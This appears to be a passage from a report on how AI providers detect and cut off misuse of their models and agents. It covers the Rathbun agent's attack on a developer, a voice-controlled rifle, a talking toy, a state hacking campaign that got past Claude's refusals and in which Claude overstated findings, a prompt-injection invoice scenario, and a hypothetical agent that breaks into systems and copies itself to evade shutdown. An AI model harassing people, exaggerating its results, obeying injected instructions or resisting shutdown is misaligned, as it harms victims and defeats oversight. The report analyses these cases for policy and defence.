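Shambaugh could see only a GitHub account, some code and a blog. None of these identified the model, because text from a model has no reliable label of its origin. Each provider could have traced the API keys to a customer account, but the keys stayed on the operator's side of the connection.

A provider could have searched its logs for "crabby-rathbun", but Shambaugh did not know which provider to ask, and it would have had good reason not to give him a customer's name. GitHub had the account's sign-up details, and a court might have ordered it to disclose them, but suing an unknown person is slow and expensive. So in his first post, Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and tell him which model the agent used and what was in its personality file.

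He also wrote there that finding the computer behind such an agent was "impossible" in practice, which was slightly too strong. By his fourth post, he had found clues that narrowed down the operator's location and background, but he kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. These clues became available only after the agent had published a great deal about itself and the operator had chosen to make a statement, so a more careful operator might have left none.

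Finding the operator might not have settled who was legally responsible. A reader of Shambaugh's first post argued that blackmail requires intent, so a person who only told an agent to contribute code would probably not be guilty if it blackmailed someone. Shambaugh wants new rules that make operators liable for their agents and let others trace an agent to its owner, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them. GitHub could check who runs an account before letting an agent use it, even if the agent ran on several companies' models or on one that its operator had downloaded.

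## Accounts closed for misuse: a robot gun, a toy bear and a hacking campaign

No provider is known to have cut off the operators of ChaosGPT or MJ Rathbun. But in 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it had acted against a hobbyist with a talking rifle and a company that sold a talking teddy bear, and Anthropic reported closing the accounts of a group of hackers. The rifle and the bear did little unless a person spoke to them, while the hackers' software could work for hours on its own.

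### The voice-controlled rifle

An engineer known as sts_3d began posting videos of a motorised swivel chair in August 2024. By November, he had turned it into a gun mount that could swing to any angle and fire, according to Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI*, a copy of an Ars Technica article. In January 2025, he drew wide attention with a video of the gun connected to OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for spoken conversation with a model.

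In the video, he tells ChatGPT that they are under attack from the front left and front right, and tells it to respond accordingly. The rifle fires what appear to be blanks to both sides, and a cheerful voice offers further help. Tangermann points out in *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* that it is unclear exactly how he connected the model to the gun. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* suggests that the model turned his speech into directions the machine could follow. If so, the arrangement resembled the meeting-room agent's tool calls, with the engineer's own software moving the gun. Ars Technica compared it to an "overwrought voice-activated remote control", and the reports don't describe the model finding targets or continuing without a command.

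OpenAI told Futurism that its policies forbid customers to use its services to make or use weapons, or to automate "certain systems that can affect personal safety". The second rule could apply to a dangerous machine that was not a weapon. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed a broader ban on activity with a high risk of physical harm, which named military uses, but it kept a rule against using its service to harm people or make weapons. It had also announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on systems to stop drone attacks, but a hobbyist had no such agreement.

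OpenAI said that before Futurism contacted it, it had "proactively identified" the breach and told the developer to stop. That doesn't establish that its monitoring found the gun. OpenAI might have noticed commands to fire in its logs, or an employee might have seen the video on social media. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI had viewed the video, although the statement it quotes doesn't mention one.

The timing makes it more likely that the video prompted OpenAI to act. The video had attracted wide attention only that week, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reported the cutoff on January 9. OpenAI therefore seems to have acted within days of the publicity, but it is unclear how long the engineer had been using the API by then.

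When he lost access, he lost the voice control and little else. He still had the rifle and the motors, and the mount had worked in November, before he demonstrated its connection to OpenAI. Gizmodo pointed out that openly released models could do the same job. He did not answer Futurism's questions, so it is not known whether he tried one.

### The FoloToy bear

Kumma was a $99 teddy bear that talked with children. Its maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, let owners choose the bear's AI model through a web portal. The default was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma for its yearly toy safety report, published on November 13, 2025.

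The bear explained sexual fetishes in detail when it ran on GPT-4o. When it ran on a model from the French company Mistral, it told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. OpenAI had no control over Mistral's model, so it could fix only part of the problem.

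OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after the report came out. It cited its ban on any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old", which covers a children's toy that describes fetishes. FoloToy said it would stop selling all its products while it ran a safety audit. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reported that R.J. Cross, who had tested the bear, welcomed the removal of one bad product but called it "far from a systemic fix".

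OpenAI runs algorithms to help ensure that its customers' products don't harm minors, according to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT in children's toys* (2026), which reproduces an article from the news site Mashable. This monitoring might have caught Kumma earlier, but either the algorithms missed the bear or OpenAI did not act on what they found. Monitoring is difficult partly because a conversation about sex may look like an adult's unless the provider knows that the customer sells toys.

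OpenAI's reviewers once asked developers who their users would be. When PIRG tested the sign-up process in 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, Futurism reported. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated toy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

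### Whether FoloToy got its access back

FoloToy quickly found another supplier. AFP saw Kumma still for sale on the company's website while sales were supposedly on hold. According to the website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

FoloToy officially resumed sales in late November, after what it called a "full week" of review and testing. Its portal offered two versions of GPT-5.1. Landymore took this to mean that OpenAI had restored access, but neither company answered when he asked. Cross could still select GPT-5.1 in December. In January 2026, OpenAI told Mashable that it had not reversed the suspension, but it did not explain how its models could appear in the portal's menu. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, did not answer Mashable's questions about whether the bear still used them.

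Officially, OpenAI had not restored FoloToy's access by January 2026, and *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a copy of another Ars Technica article, notes that nobody had disclosed the terms of the suspension. The menu entries do not prove that FoloToy still had access, because a portal's labels can be wrong. But they were not left over from an old menu, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 only in November 2025. FoloToy might have reached the model through a reseller or an account in another name, in which case the suspension would have closed one account without keeping OpenAI's models out of the toy.

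An outsider could not easily settle the question. Customers now need OpenAI's written permission to announce that a product uses its technology, unless they are naming a specific model used through its developer platform. Cross objected that this makes it harder for parents and regulators to know what is in a toy. It also makes it harder for groups like hers to notice when one provider's model causes the same problem in several products. OpenAI had relied on such a group to find Kumma.

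The bear had improved by December, when it deflected the questions about matches and fetishes that it had answered before. Cross called this "kind of the bare minimum". Wang credited stricter content rules and tighter limits on topics, while Landymore thought most of the change came from replacing GPT-4o. FoloToy had lost its main supplier, paused its sales and received a lot of bad press in the same few days, so there is no way to tell how much the suspension contributed. The suspension probably mattered less than the publicity, given how soon the company had a replacement model.

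Colleen Chien, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Mashable that providers could admit only "vetted partners" who had completed training or certification. If a provider waits for a complaint and then suspends the customer, she said, "the damage has already been done". OpenAI held that customers are solely responsible for what their products say.

### The hacking campaign of 2025

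In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

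The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to security-testing tools that anyone can download. The framework assigned tasks to several instances of Claude at once, collected the results and started the next stage. Claude also kept written records, so an operation could resume after an interruption or pass to a different person. Auto-GPT had the same basic parts in 2023, but GTG-1002 had a much stronger model and skilled operators.

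People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made four to six such decisions in each campaign and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Because these people were the attackers, their approval made the operation more effective rather than safer.

They had good reason to check Claude's work, because Claude often overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

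The campaign clearly broke Anthropic's usage policy, but the hackers got past Claude's trained refusals. Anthropic detected them because their activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. It made the case public on November 13, about two months after detecting it.

Those ten days cover only the period from detection to the end of the main investigation. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so its report doesn't show how long the hackers worked unnoticed. They had time to steal data and set up ways back in, and Anthropic found evidence that they had handed their access to other teams. Closing the accounts stopped them from using Claude through those accounts, but it could not recover the stolen data or remove anyone from a victim's network. Anthropic's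 warnings may have done more to limit the damage, because victims could then change their passwords and look for intruders.

### Weaknesses in Anthropic's account

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and its report is hard to check. The report names none of the victims and gives no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. It contains no internet addresses, file fingerprints or other technical traces that security teams could compare with their own records. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it argues that the abilities used in the campaign make Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

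The estimate of 80 to 90% is rough because Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, without defining a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude takes one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person takes two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the attack. Measured by time, the person's share would be roughly 1% to 14%. But time understates the person's role, because the person decides whether to attack. The estimate also does not seem to count the work of building the framework.

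Anthropic's shorter summary for general readers makes the model sound more impressive than the full report does. It attributes 80 to 90% of "the campaign" to AI, while the full report applies that figure only to tactical work. It also says that Claude "occasionally" invented passwords, but omits that Claude frequently overstated its findings. The summary first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

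In a later Anthropic report, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, and GTG-1002 scored 100. The group had used Claude for 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It differed from them in having a framework that could link those techniques together and act on the results. These findings are consistent with the company's original description of the campaign but don't independently confirm it, because Anthropic supplied both the data and the scoring method.

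Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is easier for outsiders to check because it includes technical indicators for a Russian espionage group and links some of the group's activity to attacks Microsoft had described two months earlier.

The same report suggests that closing GTG-1002's accounts did little to stop its method from spreading. According to Anthropic, every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, had since adopted a similar way of working. Free frameworks now reproduce much of the software, so hackers no longer need to build it themselves.

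### Monitoring and publicity

OpenAI learned about Kumma's behaviour from a published test, or at least did not act until the test was published. It probably learned about the rifle from a popular video, and in 2021 it raised its concerns about Project December within days of a newspaper article. Anthropic found GTG-1002 through its own monitoring. Guru and colleagues likewise credit automated safeguards and the company's investigators with finding their 832 accounts.

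Publicity is best at exposing misuse by people who want customers or an audience. A toymaker has to sell its product, and the engineer with the rifle posted videos of it. Spies avoid attention, so a provider can find them only through monitoring or a tip from a victim. Monitoring depends on the text of the requests looking suspicious. Anyone who bought Kumma knew it was a children's toy, but this may not have been obvious from a single conversation in OpenAI's logs.

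A provider can also act quickly once a case is public. OpenAI suspended FoloToy one day after PIRG published its results, but the bear had already been on sale.

It is harder to tell how quickly monitoring works, because providers rarely publish when misuse began. The September report gives a duration for one case, in which criminals who had broken into a company used its stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Bans are also less useful in cases like this, because closing the account punishes the company it belongs to, while the thief can move on to another stolen key.

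These cases don't show which kind of discovery is more common. Journalists mostly hear about misuse that is already public, while the results of monitoring come out only if the provider releases them. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical ones.

### 11.4 million bans

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months.

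| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | Anthropic, February 2025 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | Anthropic, July 2026 |

These figures count accounts, not people, agents or harmful acts. One person can open many accounts, and GTG-1002 used more than one. Anthropic bans customers for breaking its usage policy or terms of service, or for using Claude from a country where it is not offered. The totals are not broken down by reason, so they combine accounts opened in unsupported countries with accounts used for cyber-espionage.

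The totals also don't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches. Suppose 2 million accounts broke the rules in the second half of 2025 and 20 million did in the next six months. The 1.45 million bans in the first period would have caught 73% of the offending accounts, and the 11.4 million bans in the second would have caught only 57%. Enforcement would have got worse even though bans rose nearly eightfold. The true number of offending accounts is unknown, so the same totals could also reflect a large improvement.

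Some of the bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 in the first half of 2026, or about 11% of the number of appeals. In the previous six months, it reversed 1,700 out of 52,000, or about 3%, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. The higher rate could mean that Anthropic was wrongly banning more people or had become more willing to admit mistakes. Most banned users never appeal, so the reversals are a poor guide to how many bans were mistakes. A single mistaken ban can also cut off a whole company.

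Monitoring is easier when there is something specific to look for. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases. It found 12,614 of these by matching material to known abuse images. There is no similar set of known examples for agents. A request to test a password might come from a thief or from a company's own security staff, and Anthropic has to judge which from the surrounding activity.

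The study of 832 accounts is a better guide to how serious misuse is than the totals are. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of users as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. Their findings may not apply to other banned accounts, because they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and 832 is fewer than one for every 1,700 accounts that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone.

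To judge whether bans work, outsiders would need to know how long each operator was active, how much harm they did before losing access, and whether they came back under another name. They would also need to know what misuse the provider prevented without banning anyone. Anthropic, for example, now blocks some prohibited hacking requests on its most capable models as they arrive, and lets verified security professionals apply for an exemption. If blocking discourages hackers from trying, bans could fall because the safeguards are working.

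Some evidence suggests that stronger safeguards help. In the cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, it found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have these safeguards. The hackers all used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. They may have given up on Fable and Mythos, never needed them, or used them without Anthropic noticing.

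## Limits on agents in 2026: subscriptions and written rules

Anthropic's clearest restriction on outside agent frameworks in 2026 was to make flat-rate Claude subscribers pay extra, from April 4, to run OpenClaw on their subscriptions. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their usage policies, which now require a human to review some of what agents do. Those rules affect autonomy more directly than the extra charge does, but providers have much more trouble checking whether customers follow them.

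### Subscription logins and metered keys

API customers pay for every token. In April 2026, a million tokens of input to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 and a million tokens of output cost $15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Subscribers instead paid a fixed monthly price, from $20 for the Pro plan to $200 for the largest Max plan. Each plan limited usage per five-hour period and per week.

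At API prices, the usage included in a plan was worth much more than the plan cost. The Next Web put the ratio at more than five to one for heavy users of agents, and TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) put it at ten to one. A discount like this depends on most subscribers using only part of what they pay for. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), someone typing by hand rarely sends more than a few hundred prompts a day, whereas a coding agent running on its own can make thousands of requests.

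Frameworks got the discount by using the login for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a subscriber signs in, Claude Code receives a credential through OAuth, a common standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the password. Some frameworks used that credential for their own requests. Others ran Claude Code with the command `claude -p`, which takes one instruction, prints the result and exits, so another program can call it repeatedly.

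OpenClaw's original half-hourly check shows why this was expensive for Anthropic. The checks could use 960,000 input tokens a day, which would cost $2.88 at Sonnet 4.6's price, or about $86 a month. That is more than four times the price of a Pro plan, and it excludes any work the operator asked the agent to do.

Estimates of a busy agent's daily cost vary widely. The Next Web reported that one OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens in a day. To spend $1,000 a day on Sonnet 4.6 input, an agent would have to send 100,000 tokens every 26 seconds around the clock, so this can't have been typical. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports that metered use would cost its writer, a self-described demanding user, $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, or roughly four to eight times the price of the largest plan.

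### Anthropic's April cutoff

Early in 2026, Anthropic changed its servers so that OpenClaw and several other frameworks suddenly stopped working with subscriptions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). In mid-February the company added the restriction to its terms, which let subscribers use their logins only in Claude's own app and in Claude Code.

Anthropic then announced by email that it would enforce the rule from April 4, starting with OpenClaw and extending to all third-party frameworks. A subscriber called firloop posted the email in *Tell HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Customers could still connect OpenClaw to their Claude accounts, but Anthropic would charge for that use separately as "extra usage". The company offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance, and refunds for people who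 wanted to leave.

The email gave capacity as the reason, describing "an outsized strain on our systems". VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) describes a more technical explanation from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. Anthropic's own tools arrange their requests so that the company can reuse text it processed for earlier requests, which saves computing power. Frameworks like OpenClaw often did not, so the same work took more computing power.

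Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product, and wrote, "then they lock out open source". He and the investor Dave Morin tried to persuade the company to change its plans, but by their account only delayed enforcement by a week. According to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*, Anthropic did not directly answer the charge of copying and kept to its explanation about engineering limits.

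Subscribers in the Hacker News thread had the same argument. One pointed out that every plan already had limits, which Anthropic could have lowered, and that Claude Code's own scheduling commands could use up a plan just as quickly. This subscriber concluded that Anthropic was subsidising its own tools to keep people on its platform. Another replied that the price was based on people who sleep and take weekends off, using perhaps 15% of the maximum, whereas OpenClaw could use six to eight times as much.

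The reuse of processed text is a good reason to treat outside frameworks differently, though this reason seems weaker for frameworks that ran Claude Code itself. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in doing so, especially after Steinberger announced on February 14 that he was joining OpenAI. But if Ifeng's order of events is correct, Anthropic had begun blocking these frameworks before he announced it, so his move is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

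### Google and OpenAI

Google seems to have cut off access instead of changing what it charged. By April 2026, customers were complaining that it had disabled their Gemini accounts for breaking its terms after they used OpenClaw. One, who paid $250 a month, reported getting no warning. These complaints give only the customers' side and don't show how many people lost access or later got it back.

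OpenAI kept its subscriptions open to outside agents. In an April discussion on Hacker News, users reported that they could sign in to several third-party coding agents with their accounts for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and that OpenAI employees had approved of this on Twitter. But they couldn't find an official rule, and one asked whether a paid app could let its customers sign in this way. In May, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use, as Anthropic's subscribers were complaining about another change to their plans.

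OpenAI's choice is weak evidence that it could serve agents more cheaply, because it employed OpenClaw's creator and wanted Anthropic's customers. Axios expected every company to move away from unlimited use eventually. It also noted that Anthropic was short of computing power because programmers who relied heavily on agents preferred its models.

### Revisions from April to October

Anthropic's position soon became unclear. Peter Steinberger wrote on Hacker News that he had adapted OpenClaw to call Claude Code from the command line because Cherny had publicly allowed frameworks to do so, but that Anthropic still blocked parts of OpenClaw's prompt. Others got around the block by renaming a few things, which Steinberger refused to do.

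In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on their plan, for outside agents and other automated use. The credit would pay for tokens at API prices, and any unused part would expire at the end of the month. The developer Theo Browne calculated that this would cut some people's usage by a factor of 25.

The new system was due to start on June 15. Ifeng reported that Anthropic announced it had taken effect, then suspended it about two hours later. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) told customers that "for now, nothing has changed", and that third-party apps still counted against their ordinary subscription limits.

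That did not apply to every framework. On July 6, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduced a warning from Pi, an open-source coding agent, that Anthropic would charge subscribers by the token if they signed in with a Claude account. The warning is compatible with the June notice if billing depended on how the framework reached Claude. Pi used the subscriber's login directly, while the June notice covered apps that went through Anthropic's own software.

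On October 7, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers could spend the credits by running an agent with an API key. If a program was signed in to a plan instead, its use of `claude -p` or the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, still counted against the plan's limits.

Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* bars developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending requests through their users' plans. They should use API keys instead. A subscriber may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even on another company's platform. By December 2026, then, an operator could run an agent on Claude with an API key or extra usage, and could probably still use a plan's allowance by having the agent call Claude Code.

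### A higher price for the same autonomy

The April measure changed the price of running Claude autonomously but did not forbid it. As VentureBeat points out, Anthropic never completely prevented people from using Claude in OpenClaw. An operator with an API key could give the agent the same tools, run it for as many hours and approve as few of its actions. Anthropic's subscriptions also continued to cover unattended work done through Claude Code.

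The price still affected how people set up their agents. Steinberger changed OpenClaw to turn off the half-hourly check automatically when OpenClaw ran through Claude's command line, because the check used too many tokens. An agent without the check acts less on its own initiative, although no rule prohibited it from doing so.

However, a higher price is a poor way to prevent harm. It most affects hobbyists, who run many of the harmless agents, and least affects people with a large budget or a stolen key. A harmful agent may also need few tokens. The agent MJ Rathbun took only two hours to research and publish its attack on Scott Shambaugh.

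### OpenAI's rules from November 20

OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbade customers to automate "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas included housing, employment, credit, medicine and law. In the version that took effect on November 20, 2026, OpenAI replaced "decisions" with "actions", a term that includes transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests.

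OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents this as a clarification, but it closes a gap that matters for agents. Suppose an agent enters the wrong income on someone's housing benefit renewal form and submits it. Its operator could have argued that the 2025 rule did not apply because the agent had not decided whether the person gets the benefit. The new rule clearly covers the submission.

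OpenAI does not specify who must carry out the review or how thorough it must be. An operator might comply either by checking each of 50 proposed payments against the original invoice or by glancing at them and approving them all. The policy also does not specify whether a payment is important enough to need review.

The new version adds a rule for intermediaries that was not in the 2025 version. A company that lets other people use OpenAI's models directly must first get OpenAI's approval. The rule covers a website that sells access to dozens of models through a single account, but not a budgeting app that uses GPT to sort receipts. People who run OpenClaw with their own API keys are not intermediaries either. A company that rents out ready-made OpenClaw agents with model access included is harder to classify, because its customers can ask the model for almost anything.

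This is the closest OpenAI has come to restoring the review of applications it ended in 2022, but it applies only to businesses that pass on access. A developer can still release an agent that works unattended without describing it to OpenAI.

### Anthropic's rules from November 12

Anthropic first published guidance on agents with its usage policy of September 2025. The policy stated only that "agentic use cases must still comply", as ConductAtlas quotes it, and referred customers to a help page with examples, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*. That page forbids using agents to track others without consent, build copies of real websites, manipulate polls, run groups of fake accounts or get into someone's account with stored passwords. Nearly all the examples concern what the agent is used for. None limits how long an agent may run or requires a person to approve its actions.

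The policy that took effect on November 12, 2026, keeps that approach for most agents but sets stricter conditions for some. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, prompted partly by Claude's "longer, more independent work". The main conditions cover advice and decisions about individuals, and machines that could hurt someone.

In 2025, Anthropic already required a "qualified professional" to review advice and decisions in sensitive fields, according to ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) applied this requirement only to output that consumers would see, not to dealings between businesses. The new policy drops that distinction and lists eleven areas, such as refusing a loan, ranking job applicants or advising someone which shares to buy. A qualified person must "meaningfully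 review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

A reviewer now needs relevant training or experience, and a licence only where the law requires one. Anthropic also exempts from review some decisions that are entirely in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full. An agent may therefore approve a claim in full on its own, but a person must review a rejection. The insurer, which chose to use the agent, bears the cost of mistakes in the claimant's favour.

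Anthropic has also loosened one rule. Its 2025 policy required human review of automated content for publication, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic has removed such content from its list of high-risk uses. If MJ Rathbun wrote its article using Claude, the old rule might have required someone to read the article before it was published. An operator who sets up a similar agent today must still prevent it from harassing people, but no longer has to review its posts.

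New rules for machines apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone, for example by driving on a road, moving a heavy load or dispensing a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. Limits such as those on speed, force and temperature must be built into the machine or a separate controller, so that they hold whatever the model proposes. The machine must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Otherwise, closing a customer's account could be dangerous, because a robot might be holding a heavy load over someone at the time.

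Coscientist, the chemistry agent from Carnegie Mellon, used GPT-4, but it illustrates which activities Anthropic's rules cover. Its exercises with coloured water would probably be exempt, because Anthropic excludes laboratory machines that handle harmless materials inside enclosed instruments. Its chemical reactions might not be exempt, because the robot mixed and heated reagents without anyone approving each step.

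Rijo points out that Anthropic's new policy also lets it penalise customers on suspicion of a violation, whereas the 2025 policy allowed this only if the company learned of one. The change makes rules that are hard to check easier to enforce, but it increases the risk of penalising customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Purpose, tools, autonomy and identity

| What the rules restrict | OpenAI | Anthropic | What the provider can see |
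|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Bans on fraud, harassment, weapons and other harmful uses | Similar bans, with examples for agents | The text of requests, which may hide the purpose |
| Tools | No general limit on email, shell or bank access | Built-in safety limits for dangerous machines | Descriptions of tools, but not the machines |
| Autonomy | Human review of high-stakes actions | Qualified review of high-risk recommendations, and a person who can stop a machine | Timing and messages, but not the review itself |
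| Identity | Approval for intermediaries | Bans on disguised software and on passing off an agent as human | Logins, keys and patterns of traffic |

Neither company generally restricts the combination that made OpenClaw risky, in which one agent reads messages from strangers, runs commands and has access to private accounts. Their rules on autonomy depend on the possible consequences for people, so an agent may work for a week without supervision if it only tidies files or writes software.

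The identity rules are the easiest for a provider to check because it issues the logins and keys. It can see when one subscription sends requests all day and night, or when a single API key serves thousands of unrelated conversations. Anthropic also searched for phrases from OpenClaw's prompt, but people got past this by changing a few names. Anthropic now forbids services that "misrepresent the product or client being used" or route requests through consumer subscriptions. The ban gives Anthropic grounds to act when it finds disguised software, though it doesn't make such software easier to detect.

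Human review is much harder to check. If an agent receives a job application at 2 a.m. and sends a rejection ten seconds later, probably nobody reviewed the decision. A seven-hour delay doesn't show whether anyone did, since the operator may have been asleep. Even a message stating that a manager approved the rejection may come from the framework. To find out, the provider would have to ask the operator for records or talk to the supposed reviewer.

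Anthropic would have even more trouble checking the limits on a machine. A request might include a tool called "move_arm" and a claim that the arm stops at a certain force. The text would be the same whether a separate controller enforced that limit or the operator had invented it.

### An unattended agent with email and a bank login

A landlord who lets two flats might run an agent overnight. It can read and send her email, has her bank login, and acts without asking her first. Both companies allow this in principle, so whether she breaks their rules depends on what the agent does. The table gives a plausible reading of each policy.

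| What the agent does | With an OpenAI model | With Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a plumber's bill she has already agreed to | Probably allowed | Allowed, because she made the decision |
| Moves her savings into a fund it has chosen | Needs human review | Needs review by a qualified person |
| Rejects someone who applied to rent a flat | Needs human review | Needs qualified review, and she must tell the applicant about the AI |
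| Replies to a tenant about a leak | Allowed if it doesn't deceive the tenant | Probably allowed if it discloses that it is an AI |

The landlord is free to decide where to invest her savings, but under Anthropic's rules she might not count as qualified to review Claude's recommendation. Anthropic seems to have written the rule for companies that advise clients, and does not explain how it applies to someone whose agent advises only her. OpenAI changed a similar rule in November. It now forbids customers to build or offer tools that give *others* advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is involved.

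Anthropic forbids people to use Claude to get around the terms of other services. If the landlord's bank does not let customers share their passwords with software, she could break Anthropic's policy by giving the agent her login, even if the agent only used it to pay the plumber.

A criminal might email the landlord a false invoice containing a hidden instruction for her agent to pay it at once. If the agent obeys, the criminal has committed fraud, but the landlord has also failed to keep control of her agent, and Anthropic's policy makes her responsible for what it does with connected accounts. The provider might recognise the hidden text as a prompt injection and block the request. If it does not, the payment may look like any other, and she cannot use the policy to recover the money.

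She could follow both sets of rules without giving up the agent. Her framework could let it read messages and draft replies overnight, pay bills from a list of known suppliers up to a fixed amount, and hold everything else until morning. A qualified adviser would have to review any investment. The payment limit should be set in the framework or at the bank, where text in an email cannot change it. Anthropic requires such separate limits for dangerous machines but not for bank accounts.

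### Verified customers

An identity check links an account to a real person or organisation, so the provider knows more about its customer than an email address and a card number. Providers also use these checks to decide who may do things they normally block. Customers can apply for "adjusted safeguards" through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. A security company might use the cyber program to test its clients' networks without Claude's filters blocking the work. OpenAI's Daybreak levels for cybersecurity serve a similar purpose.

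OpenAI can also grant individual partners exceptions to its usage policies. Each exception covers only the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI has approved, and may require a written contract. Customers need approval for any national security work, and since November the policy has explicitly required it for law enforcement too.

These programmes depend on the subject of the work, not on how autonomous the agent is. A security tester needs approval to use certain abilities even when checking every command by hand. The landlord needs no approval to let an agent use her bank account while she sleeps, because neither usage policy requires an identity check to run an agent. Her agent may be able to do more damage to her tenants than the tester's could, but it only makes requests about ordinary things like rent and repairs.

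Approval also relies on what customers report about themselves. A provider can confirm that a security company exists and employs the user. It can then compare the requests with the project the company described, for example by looking for the names of networks the company was not hired to test. But it can't tell from the requests whether the user is watching the agent.

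## Whether the provider's power to cut off access is enough

Soon after Auto-GPT appeared in 2023, a reader of Seth Herd's essay *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* argued that agents are safer on a closed model than on open weights. The reader imagined a later version of Auto-GPT that breaks into a supercomputer, or tricks IT staff by email, in pursuit of some other goal. It might also obtain extra API keys and start copies of itself. But every copy would need OpenAI's model for each step, so OpenAI could stop them all by refusing their requests. An agent on open weights could keep copying itself because no single company could shut it down.

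The reader also hoped that a frightening accident caused by an agent OpenAI could still stop would push governments to act before a worse accident happened. Another reader thought the choice between OpenAI's API and an open model "seems a small detail", since people would try both.

### Five conditions

A provider can stop a dangerous agent by cutting off access only if all of these are true:

- The agent cannot continue without the provider's model.
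- The provider can recognise the agent among its customers' other software.
- The provider chooses to act.
- The operator cannot replace the model.
- The provider acts before the agent does serious harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding when the ones above it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the cut-off would fail about two times in three.

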